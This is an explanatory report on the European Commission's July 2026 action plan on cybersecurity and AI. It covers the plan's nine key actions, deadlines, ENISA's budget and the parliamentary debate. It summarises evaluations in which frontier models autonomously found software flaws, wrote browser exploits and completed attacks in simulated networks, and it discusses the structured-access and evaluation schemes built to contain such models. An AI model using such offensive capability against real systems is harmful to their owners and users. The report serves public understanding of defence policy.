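# The European Commission's July 2026 Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI: Its Measures, Who Carries Them Out and by When

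## Why the Commission wrote the plan, and the laws it builds on

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a twelve-page policy document on how the most advanced AI models affect the security of Europe's computer systems. The Commission, the EU's executive, adopted it in Strasbourg on 7 July 2026 as COM(2026) 577 and issued a two-page factsheet summarising it. The plan covers both attackers' use of AI and the use of AI for defence. Most of its content is in nine numbered commitments, called key actions. Each has a responsible body, and all but one have a date.

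The plan is a communication, a text in which the Commission sets out its policy and announces what it intends to do. The Commission addressed it to the European Parliament, the Council (where ministers of the member states meet) and the EU's two advisory committees. Communications are not legally binding; the EU makes binding rules mainly through regulations, which apply directly in every member state, and directives, which member states must first turn into national law. The plan therefore creates no new duties for AI companies, hospitals or governments, and there is no legal penalty if a key action is late. Where the Commission writes that member states "must" apply certain cybersecurity rules, the obligation comes from laws already in force. The Commission also says that the planned guidance about access to restricted models "will not introduce new obligations for providers".

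### The release of Mythos

The plan's timing is hard to explain without Claude Mythos Preview, though the plan does not name it. The American company Anthropic announced this AI model, which is unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, in April 2026 and decided not to release it to the public. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, an article of 21 April that the Commission cites, reports that the model, working on its own, had found thousands of serious flaws, many of them previously unknown and some in code decades old. When Anthropic set it to attack the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, it produced a working exploit (code that uses a flaw to break in) 181 times in several hundred attempts, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two.

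Anthropic gave Mythos only to members of a programme called Project Glasswing, which included twelve launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical infrastructure. Members could use the model only for defensive work. Giving a powerful model to selected users under set conditions is usually called structured access. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for defenders, but it relied on identity checks and tiers of access.

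This raised two problems for Europe. First, a model that finds flaws at that rate is dangerous if attackers get hold of it or build their own. Second, a company outside the EU decided which defenders could use it first. US export controls were one example of the second problem, and another was that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait for access to Mythos. European governments and the European Parliament pressed for a response. The European Commission says the availability of such models often results from "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" and treats access as a question of technological sovereignty as well as security.

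### The evidence the Commission cites

The Commission cites three sources, in footnotes on the first page, for its account of what AI can now do and how attackers use it. One is from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier AI models, and concerns the growing ability of models to work alone. The Commission defines frontier AI models as "the most advanced AI models available or under development".

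AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, is based on self-contained hacking exercises, such as breaking into a web application or working out how a program functions without its source code. The researchers assigned each exercise the time a human expert would need, timing real experts on over a third of the exercises and using experts' estimates for the rest. They then used each model's successes and failures to calculate the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. To keep models comparable, they stopped every attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

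These task lengths have grown roughly exponentially. In November 2025 AISI estimated that they doubled every eight months, which means growing a little under threefold in a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, which means growing almost sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a steeper trend, and the Commission writes only that the pace "may be getting faster".

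The estimate depends little on the choice of models, since leaving out any single one keeps the doubling time before Mythos between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The evidence from long tasks is weaker. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the collection could no longer measure the limit of the model's ability. Other groups have found similar speeds. AISI derives 4.2 months from the software-engineering tests of METR, a non-profit research group, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimates 5.7 months since 2024. However, Lyptus used METR's method, so any fault in measuring models by human working time would affect all of these estimates.

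AISI's next publication on the subject suggested that the doubling time could be shorter than 4.7 months. *More compute, more capability*, from around the start of July 2026, raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million. The task length that the best models could handle rose from roughly two hours to 14. The trend for models of the past year became about 60% steeper, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. The measured speed of progress thus depends partly on how much computing the tester pays for, and a well-funded attacker could pay for more than AISI did. In late November 2026, the list of posts on AISI's website showed no newer estimate of task lengths.

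None of this measures success against a defended target. AISI also ran the models in cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attack does no real harm. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, and in three of ten it completed a second range that no model had finished before. But these networks were small and undefended, and the model started with some access to them. AISI states that its results do not show how such abilities carry over to "defended, real-world systems". The Commission's footnote mentions that the tests were controlled. Its main text goes beyond the results to a forecast that these capabilities could "in the near future" become weapons against critical infrastructure, which is a reasonable possibility to prepare for.

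CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions against cyberattacks, also argues that defenders have too little time to fix flaws. Traditionally, someone discovers a flaw, the software maker publishes a patch (a fix), and users test and install it, which typically takes large organisations 30 to 60 days. CERT-EU, drawing on Google's *M-Trends 2026* report, puts the average time to exploit a newly disclosed flaw at minus seven days, down from 63 days in 2018. The negative figure means that attackers exploited flaws, on average, before the patch was published. This is good evidence that defenders have too little time, but only indirect evidence that AI is the reason, because CERT-EU does not break the figure down by whether attackers used AI.

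CERT-EU's own experiment is more telling. In the weeks before the Mythos announcement, its staff built a team of AI agents from publicly available models and ran it on real applications. The agents consistently found exploitable flaws and wrote patches for them. The article gives no counts or error rates, so the result is hard to compare with others. Even without those figures, the experiment supports CERT-EU's conclusion that a well-resourced criminal group or hostile state could build the same system from the same models. CERT-EU also explains why better tools do not help attackers and defenders equally. An attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to check every reported flaw, including false positives, and make sure that each patch breaks nothing else.

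The Commission expects such abilities to spread beyond a few closed models, so keeping those models away from criminals may not be enough. Open models, which anyone can download and run, are catching up. Measurements published shortly after the plan partly support this. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models of mid-2026 were four to seven months behind the closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. But the closed models they had caught up with all predated Mythos. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, judged Kimi K3, a Chinese model about to be released openly, "significantly below" the newest closed models. No open model had yet been shown to match the leap in ability that alarmed European governments.

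The Commission relies on ENISA for its account of what attackers do. The plan's statement that AI has "become a defining element of the threat landscape" comes almost word for word from the summary of *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), a study of 4,875 incidents between July 2024 and June 2025. The body of the study is more restrained. Its section on AI, titled "Predictable use of AI", describes criminals and state-backed groups mostly using ordinary chatbots to do familiar things faster: writing deceptive emails, researching targets and producing malicious code. About 77% of the recorded incidents were attempts to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Political activists made most of these attempts, which ENISA says had very little effect.

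The study's best-known number should also be treated with caution. According to the summary, AI-supported campaigns made up more than 80% of observed social engineering (tricking people rather than machines) worldwide by early 2025. The section on AI makes a narrower claim, that over 80% of phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or opening malicious files) "used AI to some extent" between September 2024 and February 2025. Boutemeur and colleagues took that figure from KnowBe4, a company that sells anti-phishing training. The Commission used the study's phrase about a defining element but left out the number.

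A study that ends in June 2025 cannot provide evidence about Mythos. Its successor, ENISA (2026), appeared in September and covers 2025. It records the "continued integration" of AI into attacks by criminals and states, again without a fundamental change. According to Kitson (2026), in *European cyber security watchdog*, the agency in November rated the EU threat level for 2025 and 2026 as "substantial" and named AI and geopolitical instability as the two causes of growing complexity. The case for the plan therefore depends more on what models can do in tests than on damage that European agencies had recorded by the summer of 2026. Waiting for such records would also have carried a risk, since ENISA notes that espionage campaigns are often discovered only months or years later.

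### Five laws already in place

ENISA (2026) concluded in a July paper on cybersecurity in the era of frontier AI that "security fundamentals matter more than ever". EU law already requires much of what ENISA means by fundamentals, which helps to explain why the Commission chose a plan over a new law. The Commission considers the existing framework able to withstand changes in technology "if implemented effectively". Five laws make up most of that framework.

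**The AI Act** (Regulation 2024/1689) is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It requires makers of the most advanced general-purpose models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks) to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm to public safety or health, for example. These include the risk that a model helps people carry out cyberattacks. Makers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

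**The Cyber Resilience Act**, or CRA (Regulation 2024/2847), requires manufacturers who sell hardware or software products in the EU to design them to be secure and to handle their vulnerabilities, the flaws an attacker can exploit, throughout their life cycle. Duties to report vulnerabilities and incidents took effect in September 2026, and the whole law applies from 11 December 2027.

**The NIS2 Directive** (Directive 2022/2555) sets cybersecurity duties for organisations in 18 critical sectors, including energy, transport, health, drinking water, public administration, food and waste management. Because it is a directive, it depends on national laws, and in July 2026 the Commission was still urging member states to adopt and apply them.

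The **Digital Operational Resilience Act** (DORA, Regulation 2022/2554) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage the risks of their computer systems, test those systems and report serious incidents. For these firms, DORA's more specific rules replace the matching duties under NIS2.

**The Cyber Solidarity Act** (Regulation 2025/38) provides practical help with preparing for, detecting and responding to large attacks. Its instruments include the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of trusted private companies that member states can call on after a serious incident. Member states can also convert unused Reserve services into preventive work, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, and the Commission encourages them to do this to counter AI-powered threats.

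### The bodies involved and the three pillars

ENISA, the EU Agency for Cybersecurity, has the widest role in the plan after the Commission, with a part in six of the nine key actions. The EU set it up in 2004 to advise member states, and it also publishes guidance and threat reports and runs shared services such as the European vulnerability database. CERT-EU is the central cybersecurity team for the EU's own institutions and agencies. The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the Commission's in-house science service and will work with ENISA on a platform for testing AI. The AI Office, also part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The European Cybersecurity Competence Centre (ECCC) manages EU funding for cybersecurity and supports a planned competition for AI that repairs software flaws.

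The European Commission groups the key actions into three pillars of three actions each. Under the first, "Making frontier AI safe, accessible and deployable for European cybersecurity", it wants European experts to examine powerful models before release and European defenders to get access to them and try them out safely. The second, "Preparing the EU's cyber ecosystem for the age of AI", is meant to help critical sectors and smaller companies withstand AI-powered attacks and repair vulnerabilities faster, beginning with open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse. The third, "Scaling European AI capabilities for cyber", covers the money, computing power and trained people that Europe would need to build and run its own AI tools for cybersecurity. A further chapter, on cooperation with the G7, NATO and other partners, contains no key action.

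## The nine key actions: who carries them out and by when

The European Commission states each key action in a single sentence. The table below combines these sentences with the main text, which sometimes names further partners. An action dated Q4 2026 (October to December) is due by 31 December. "As of Q3 2026" means the work starts between July and September and has no fixed end date.

| No. | Key action | Lead | Supporting bodies | Date |
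|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluation capacity: a European body or group that assesses AI models independently of their makers | Commission | None named | 2027 |
| 2 | Blueprint: guidance on structured access to models with advanced cyber capabilities | Commission | ENISA | Q4 2026 |
| 3 | Testing platform: a secure place to try out AI for cyber defence | ENISA and JRC | CERT-EU, Europol, other EU bodies, sectoral authorities, member states | Q4 2026 |
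| 4 | Guidance on AI-powered threats and on the safe use of AI in cybersecurity | ENISA | European supervisory authorities, other EU bodies | As of Q3 2026 |
| 5 | Vulnerability management that can keep up with AI | No single lead: Commission, member states, ENISA and industry | None beyond these four | As of Q3 2026 |
| 6 | First pilot of a campaign to secure critical open-source software | ENISA | Commission, member states, open-source communities, other EU bodies, industry | Q4 2026 |
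| 7 | Grand Challenge: a competition for AI that helps repair software flaws | Commission | ECCC, ENISA | Q4 2026 |
| 8 | Access to the computing power of AI Factories for cyber defence | Commission and member states | None named | None |
| 9 | Training modules on AI for cybersecurity professionals | Commission | Member states, industry | Q4 2026 |

### What would count as done

Some of the nine key actions are worded as much weaker commitments than others. Of the five due by the end of 2026, only the Blueprint and the testing platform require a finished product.

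The Commission "will define" the Blueprint, and this action will be complete once it publishes guidance with the contents that the plan lists, such as criteria for choosing organisations, security conditions, and measures for when a provider or a foreign government withdraws access. The stated purpose is to ensure that European organisations get access safely and in time, but providers are free to ignore the guidance, so the Commission could complete the action without any hospital or power company getting a model sooner.

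ENISA and the JRC "will develop" the testing platform. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology and security, was more definite about the date, promising in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* to set up the platform "already by the end of 2026". That is less than six months after the plan's adoption, but the JRC already manages a platform that it could upgrade. A fair test of the promise is whether an organisation from outside the EU institutions can run a trial on the platform by the end of the year.

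The open-source campaign and the Grand Challenge only have to start by December. ENISA "will launch a first pilot" of the campaign by choosing a first set of software components and starting to match their maintainers with sponsors. The campaign is meant to speed up patching, but that result could only show later, and the Commission intends to expand the campaign only if the pilot succeeds. The Commission "will launch" the Grand Challenge by opening the competition to entrants, and a working system for repairing flaws would come later.

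The deadline for training is ambiguous. The Commission "will work with" member states and industry to develop modules, and the December date could be for finishing the courses or for starting work on them. The factsheet's wording, "Start developing trainings", suggests the latter. Courses that security staff can take would be better evidence of progress, but the Commission has not clearly promised any by December.

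ENISA "will issue" the guidance from the third quarter and keep it up to date, so the first relevant document will only start a task that has no set end. ENISA published its July paper on frontier AI on the same day as the plan. According to CISO Community's *Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era, the view of ENISA* (2026), a news item for security managers, the agency intended to align the paper's recommendations with the plan.

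For vulnerability management, the Commission, member states, ENISA and industry "will cooperate in view of making" existing practices and tools fit for the age of AI. Taken literally, this could be satisfied by a few joint meetings. Based on the main text, better tests would be whether ENISA has upgraded the European vulnerability database and whether member states have revised their national policies on coordinated vulnerability disclosure (reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it before making it public). However, the Commission mostly writes that they "should" do these things, and with no single lead, it would be hard to say who was responsible if they did not.

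The Commission's own documents differ most on the evaluation capacity. In the communication, the Commission "will support the establishment" of the capacity, with the date 2027. The factsheet gives 2027 for "launching a call", an invitation to apply to set it up. But the European Commission's press release of 7 July, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the capacity as "expected to be operational in 2027". A call that opened in November 2027 would fit the factsheet but would almost certainly make the press release wrong. Since the Commission told the public to expect a working body, the sensible test is whether that body has begun evaluating models by the end of 2027.

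The weakest commitment concerns AI Factories, EU-supported centres that give companies and researchers computing time on public supercomputers. The Commission and the member states "will aim to make available access" to them, with no date or stated amount of computing time, so it would be hard for the Commission to fall short. The action could reasonably be called done when a cybersecurity team can apply for computing time to test or train a defensive model and get it.

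### What the factsheet leaves out

The European Commission's factsheet covers all nine actions, but it would be a poor basis for checking whether anyone had carried them out. It names responsible bodies for only two, the guidance and vulnerability management, and does not mention the JRC or the ECCC. It also omits the condition that the evaluation capacity "must include cybersecurity" and the aim of running models on "sovereign compute", meaning computing power under European control. It changes the communication's "will aim to make available access" to "Facilitate access", which is a stronger promise.

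The factsheet also appears to give a date for the AI Factories. Its part on the third pillar lists three actions but only two dates, "As of 2026" and "Q4 2026". Because the communication puts the Grand Challenge and the training modules in the fourth quarter, "As of 2026" must belong to the AI Factories. The same reading appears in the European Outdoor Group's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for companies in the outdoor industry. The date is imprecise because access is to come as the Factories "become gradually operational", which would fit both a handful of users in late 2026 and general access years later. The communication, which is the authoritative text, gives no date for this action.

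The European Outdoor Group's summary also reports that Virkkunen told the European Parliament that seven of the nine actions would begin implementation in the autumn. Parliament's own summary of the session, *Plenary round-up* (Ferguson, Sochacka and Scipioni, 2026), records only that the plenary addressed the plan. The number is also absent from Virkkunen's published remarks and from Roccia's account of the debate in *A view from Brussels*. The statement is therefore second-hand but plausible, because exactly seven actions have dates in the second half of 2026, all except the evaluation capacity and access to AI Factories. Even if Virkkunen did say it, the plan requires more than a start in the autumn for the Blueprint and the testing platform, which should exist by the end of December.

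### Commitments outside the nine

The Commission made further commitments in the main text of the communication without listing them as key actions. None of these has a date:

- The Commission will propose criteria for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that assess models for the purposes of the Code of Practice.
- The Commission will set up a working group on the security risks of frontier AI in defence and in critical systems with both civilian and military uses. Members will include ENISA, the European Defence Agency and the member states.
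- ENISA will update the European Cybersecurity Skills Framework, a set of standard job profiles, by adding AI skills and, where necessary, new roles.
- ENISA will build a catalogue of AI services that help with patching and repairing open-source software.
- ENISA will speed up the mapping of critical open-source components, a task that comes from the EU's Open Source Strategy of June 2026.
- The Commission will "regularly assess" how the plan is being carried out and change actions where necessary.

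Outside the nine key actions, most of the commitments that have dates concern money. By the end of 2026, for example, the Commission expects to start three research projects on AI for cyber defence and to enable new investments in cybersecurity and AI companies.

The missing date matters most for the review of the plan. The Commission has not said how often it will assess progress or promised to publish the results. Until it does, anyone following the plan has to track its progress through separate announcements by the Commission, ENISA, the JRC and the ECCC.

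### ENISA's workload and resources

ENISA has a part in six of the nine key actions and leads or jointly leads three of them: the testing platform, the guidance and the open-source campaign. The Commission also gives it at least five tasks outside the nine. Four are in the list above: the skills framework, the service catalogue, the open-source mapping and a place in the defence working group. The fifth is to explore how AI companies could share more of what they know about threats. That makes eleven, or fewer if the mapping and the catalogue are counted as part of the open-source campaign, which they both support. ENISA also runs the Cybersecurity Reserve, which the Commission wants member states to use more.

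The plan gives ENISA no additional staff or money for this. ENISA's *Statement of revenue and expenditure for the 2026 financial year* (2026) shows a budget of €27.2 million and 83 posts, the same number as in 2025. The 2025 budget was €51.2 million, but that included about €24.5 million in other contributions, for which the 2026 budget has only a placeholder. Without those contributions, the budget rose by less than 2%. Almost 60% of the 2026 budget goes to staff and €6.9 million to operational work, slightly less than the year before.

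The Commission also pays ENISA for specific jobs through contribution agreements. According to ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026), the Commission and ENISA signed agreements worth €28.1 million in 2025, one of which covers running the Cybersecurity Reserve. The sum is large for such a small agency, but ENISA cannot freely spend it on writing the Blueprint or opening a testing platform.

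ENISA's regular budget has little slack. In 2025 the agency had filled 98% of its posts and committed 99.96% of its budget. It hired 21 people that year, but staff turnover rose from 4.49% to 6.42%, above the management board's target of less than 5%. The 83 posts exclude contract staff; Euronews (2024) put the whole workforce at just over 100. ENISA also has a heavy existing workload. The annex on tasks assigned to it by EU laws takes up more than 40 pages of its work programme, the *Single Programming Document 2026-2028* (2026).

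Complaints about ENISA's resources predate the plan. In November 2024, Euronews reported that EU governments had asked for "adequate resources" to match the agency's growing responsibilities. The think tank interface found that ENISA needed more staff than its budget allowed and that its requests for resources went unmet. In January 2026, the Commission proposed a replacement for the Cybersecurity Act, the law that defines ENISA's role. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) acknowledged that the agency's tasks had grown without a comprehensive revision of its resources, and that this had led to inefficiencies and too little priority for core work.

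ENISA does not have to pay for everything itself. It shares responsibility for the testing platform with the JRC, and the platform's users will cover their own costs and bring their own tools. Sponsors are supposed to provide people or AI tools for the open-source campaign. Some of the work also extends what ENISA already does, and its management board was very satisfied with its performance in 2025. But even before the Commission added the campaign, the board had asked ENISA to intensify its work on open-source software under the Cyber Resilience Act. The timing seems a more serious problem than the number of tasks, because the Blueprint, the testing platform, the campaign and the Grand Challenge all fall due in the same quarter and all require ENISA's specialists.

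The proposed replacement for the Cybersecurity Act would give ENISA more money, but too late for these deadlines. According to the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2*, a summary of the proposal, ENISA would receive an estimated €341 million for 2028 to 2034. That is about €49 million a year, 81.5% more than in 2025. ENISA would also charge fees for some of its services. It would take on more work, including a common EU service for managing vulnerabilities and EU-wide schemes to certify people's cybersecurity skills. Parliament and the Council must both approve the law, and according to the European Outdoor Group, Virkkunen urged Parliament in July to move quickly.

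The 81.5% increase is correct only if the starting point is ENISA's regular budget of about €27 million. With the other contributions included, ENISA already had €51.2 million in 2025, slightly more than the proposed yearly average. How much the agency would actually grow therefore depends on how much the Commission continues to pay it through separate agreements after 2027.

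## The Commission's case for the plan and the main criticisms

When the European Parliament debated AI and cybersecurity before the plan came out, almost nobody questioned that Europe had fallen behind, according to The European Conservative's *Europe’s Cyber Wake-Up*. The disagreement is over the remedy. The Commission wants governments and companies to carry out existing laws, with better coordination. Some critics find the plan too weak to influence American AI companies, others want Europe to put its own technology first, and others think European regulation is part of the problem.

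### The Commission: enforce existing laws first

Virkkunen told reporters on 7 July that no new legislation would accompany the plan, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. She had taken the same position in a debate in Parliament on 19 May, when she told members of the European Parliament (MEPs) that EU law "already provides us with the legal framework and operational tools needed", as reported in Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*.

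Existing laws cover AI developers, software manufacturers and the critical organisations that run the software. A new law would also be slow, and lawmakers would have to write it before anyone had seen the models it would apply to. The Cyber Resilience Act dates from 2024 and does not fully apply until December 2027. At the pace AISI estimated in February, the length of the hacking tasks that AI can handle would double about eight times over a period that long.

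The Commission believes Europe lacks coordination. Each AI company sets its own criteria for who may use a restricted model, most of the leading independent evaluators are outside the EU, and Europe's AI security tools remain "fragmented, insufficiently tested in operational environments". The Commission therefore proposes one set of access criteria for everyone and a shared testing platform that reuses existing cyber ranges where possible. It calls the plan "an initial and targeted response", and Virkkunen said in May that she was willing to consider further steps.

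The weak point in the Commission's case is its own condition that governments and companies implement the laws effectively. NIS2 dates from 2022, and Virkkunen was still pressing member states to implement it when she presented the plan. One of the laws she cited in May, the revised Cybersecurity Act, was only a proposal. The Commission urges governments to move faster, but the plan gives it no new way to make them.

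Some MEPs had argued in the spring that the laws were inadequate. Members of the European Parliament's internal market committee warned on 6 May that the EU lacked sufficient rules for the security risks of models such as Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. In the debate on 19 May, Leïla Chaibi of The Left group said that European legislation "is not sufficient". Her colleague Elena Kountoura said that models with offensive capabilities must not be freely accessible without supervision.

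The AI Act partly meets Kountoura's demand. Since August the Commission has been able to require information from the maker of such a model, fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and have the model restricted or withdrawn. These powers help keep dangerous models off the European market, but none of the powers the Commission lists in the plan would let it order an American company to give a model to a European hospital.

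### Recommendations and negotiated access

The most common criticism in the press centres on that gap. In *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, a report for Euronews, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that Brussels had little to offer beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access with American companies. The report also mentioned unnamed critics who saw the plan as a typical EU reflex to produce paperwork. In *Le timide plan de l'UE face aux modèles IA spécialisés en cybersécurité*, an article in the French trade publication Le Monde Informatique, Dominique Filippone called the plan timid and wrote that the Commission does not go beyond stating intentions and has no power to constrain models that are mostly American.

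Recent events support the critics. Earlier in 2026 the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which barred foreign nationals, including customers in the EU, from using them. It later restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 too. European customers regained access when the US government reversed its decision. Bertuzzi reports that ENISA and other European authorities got limited access to Mythos after intense lobbying by Brussels, so they had no legal right to it.

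"Recommendations" fairly describes the Blueprint and ENISA's guidance. It fits the testing platform, the Grand Challenge and the evaluation capacity less well, because public bodies would have to build or run them. Some of these measures also depend on the AI companies. Organisations will bring their own model access to the testing platform, so they can test a restricted model there only if its maker has already given them access. An independent evaluator also needs the maker's cooperation to examine a model before its release.

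Filippone's point about constraint also needs qualifying. The Commission can constrain American companies on safety through the AI Act, but it cannot make them share a model. A binding EU law on access would not fully solve this, because it could not have overridden an American export ban. Europe's problem may therefore be a lack of bargaining power more than a lack of law.

The Record suggests that the EU will have to rely on regulation and its market of around 450 million customers. In May, Markéta Gregorová of the Greens had already urged Europe to use its market and regulatory power to obtain Mythos "at any cost and as quickly as possible". The Commission chose a gentler approach, and has promised only to explore buying access jointly with member states, which could give Europe some weight in negotiations.

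### European capability first

Aura Salla, a Finnish MEP from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), said in the July debate that "our dependency is not primarily about AI models." In her view, the main dependency is on the infrastructure the models rely on, and Europe has strong AI research but too few companies working at the frontier. If she is right, Europe would remain exposed even if it had guaranteed access to Mythos or a European model that ran in American data centres. Commission figures cited by The Record show that European companies' share of Europe's cloud market has fallen from about 29% in 2017 to about 15%. Three companies from outside the EU hold more than 70%.

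The Commission agrees with much of this. It warns in the plan that without its own computing power, models and data infrastructure, Europe will remain a user of systems that "others can suddenly switch off". Virkkunen argued that building European frontier models, though expensive, will cost less than not building them.

The difficulty is money, since the European Commission estimates that frontier AI needs hundreds of billions of euros, more than public budgets can cover. The Record compared two European sums mentioned in the plan, €200 million for research and €100 million for defence technology companies, with the roughly $125 billion it expected Meta alone to spend on capital investment in 2026. At that rate, Meta would spend the European total in about a day. The comparison is somewhat unfair because neither European sum is meant to pay for a frontier model, but the Commission does not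 name any sum for that purpose.

Time is also a problem for those who want to build first. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch MEP from the liberal Renew Europe group, said in May that Europe had "a few months at most" to build its own systems. That is too short to build large data centres and train a competitive model in them. If his deadline is right, Europe will need either access to American models or wider use of open ones in the meantime. The Commission recommends that organisations start using open models now, and a foreign government would find it hard to cut off models they have already downloaded.

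### Regulation as the obstacle

Complaints that Europe regulates too much are harder to attribute. The European Outdoor Group reported that MEPs in the July debate were divided over whether the main barrier was excessive regulation or insufficient investment. Roccia described a similar split over whether to deregulate or to enforce existing rules better. Neither account names the MEPs on each side.

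The best evidence for this view is that, according to Bertuzzi, OpenAI and Anthropic have so far preferred to have the UK's AISI evaluate their models because it has no regulatory power. A company has reason to show an evaluator less if it expects the findings to lead to a fine. Stricter rules could therefore leave Europe knowing less about dangerous models than Britain does. But when testing is voluntary, a company can stop cooperating whenever the results become inconvenient.

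The Center for Cybersecurity Policy (2026), an American policy group, argued that if Europe's procedures for access and evaluation differ much from those of the US and other partners, AI companies will have to go through several inconsistent processes, and defenders will get useful tools later. It also warned that once AI finds many more flaws, companies may struggle to investigate, confirm and report them within the Cyber Resilience Act's deadlines. This second concern is plausible but easy to overstate. The Act's reporting duty covers flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so finding many more flaws would not automatically lead to many more reports. The number would rise if attackers also exploited more of them, which the Commission expects.

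Some industry groups complained about regulation, but techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, worried instead that the emphasis on European sovereignty could sideline companies from outside the EU (*EU Commission publishes Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It found the Commission's willingness to work with partners such as the G7 and NATO encouraging.

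The Commission defends existing law, but it also wants to simplify regulation. According to the European Outdoor Group, Virkkunen used the July debate to ask Parliament to move quickly on the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify EU digital rules. The plan creates no new obligations, so people who want less regulation have little to object to in it. They object mainly to the existing laws that the Commission wants to enforce.

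### The debate in Parliament

Parliament debated the plan on 7 July, the day the Commission adopted it. Roccia reported that MEPs from across the political spectrum largely supported it and broadly agreed that public purchasing should create demand for European technology. Salvatore De Meo, an Italian member of the EPP, called the plan "a strategic choice" for Europe's security and competitiveness and said people must always guide the development of AI, according to Eunews' *AI and cybersecurity* (2026). Groothuis, for Renew Europe, warned companies that hackers with the latest models "will try to put you out of business".

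The available press accounts of the debate quote only members of the EPP and Renew Europe. The best guide to the other groups' views is the debate of 19 May, seven weeks earlier, when MEPs said what they wanted the Commission to do. The table below compares the demands that Agence Europe recorded with the closest match in the July plan.

| Political group | What its speakers asked for on 19 May | Closest match in the plan |
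|---|---|---|
| EPP (centre-right) | A strategy on AI-powered threats; priority for European companies; reciprocity with US companies | The plan as a whole; nothing on reciprocity |
| S&D (centre-left) | Investment in cybersecurity and cloud computing; "equivalent firepower" to Mythos | Access to AI Factories, with no date; general support for European frontier models |
| Patriots for Europe (right-wing to far-right) | Money for protecting infrastructure, security testing and practical exercises | Testing platform with cyber ranges |
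| ECR (conservative) | European AI models, cloud services and computing power | AI Factories; the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | ENISA as a task force on AI cybersecurity; certification of AI security tools | More tasks for ENISA; no certification scheme |
| Greens/EFA | Pressure to obtain Mythos quickly; a European "AI defence shield" | Voluntary Blueprint on access |
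| The Left | Supervision of models with offensive capabilities; investment in companies such as France's Mistral AI | AI Act enforcement; evaluation capacity |
| ESN (far-right) | Investment to get European companies started | EU investments in cybersecurity and AI companies |

The EPP, S&D, Renew Europe and The Left had all called for a dedicated strategy, so the broad support in July is not surprising. The plan falls furthest short of MEPs' demands for large sums of money and for pressure on American companies.

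By early December 2026, no Council conclusions, parliamentary resolution or formal position of a national government on the plan had come to light. Nor had any statement about it from the Dublin summit on 13 November, where EU leaders discussed AI (Euronews, *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit*, 2026). The clearest view from the Council predates the plan and is close to the Commission's own position. Marilena Raouna, a deputy minister from Cyprus, which then chaired the Council, told MEPs on 19 May that cooperation with industry was "essential" and that Europe needed more technological autonomy. She also pointed to the powers that the AI Act would give the Commission in August.

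### The disputed questions

Four questions lie behind these disagreements:

- Can voluntary guidance secure access to restricted models? The Commission is counting on AI companies to follow the Blueprint because clear criteria would be useful to them too. Critics doubt that this will be enough when a company, or the US government, has reasons to refuse.
- Who should evaluate the most advanced models, and when? Virkkunen says that the AI Act requires evaluation before a model enters the EU market. Technology companies dispute that the rules apply so early, and leading AI companies have preferred an evaluator without regulatory power.
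- Is basic security enough? The Commission and ENISA put their faith in fundamentals such as fast patching. Whether that works depends on how quickly organisations can install fixes once attackers use AI to find and exploit flaws.
- Can Europe build its own frontier models? Almost everyone in the debate wants it to, but nobody has yet said who would provide the hundreds of billions of euros, or how Europe should protect itself until the models are ready.

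## Evaluating advanced models before release

The European Commission wants Key Action 1 to reduce Europe's reliance on foreign evaluators of AI models. AI companies already test their models for dangerous abilities, and some also invite outsiders to test them. The Commission calls it "a matter of urgency" to have some of that outside expertise, and the necessary equipment, in Europe.

### How the evaluation capacity would work

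The Commission describes the process only in outline, partly in footnotes. Pieced together, it looks like this:

1. The Commission opens a call, and organisations apply to set up the capacity. They must be able to evaluate models for cybersecurity risks. The Commission also mentions risks in biotechnology.
2. The maker of an advanced model picks the capacity as its outside evaluator. It could pick another one instead, since the Commission wants to offer "a European choice", not a monopoly.
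3. The evaluators examine what the model can do, such as finding and exploiting software flaws on its own, and how well the maker's safeguards work.
4. The maker uses the results to decide which risks it still has to reduce.
5. The maker sends the evaluators' report to the AI Office along with its Model Report, the document in which it explains the model's risks and its own safeguards.

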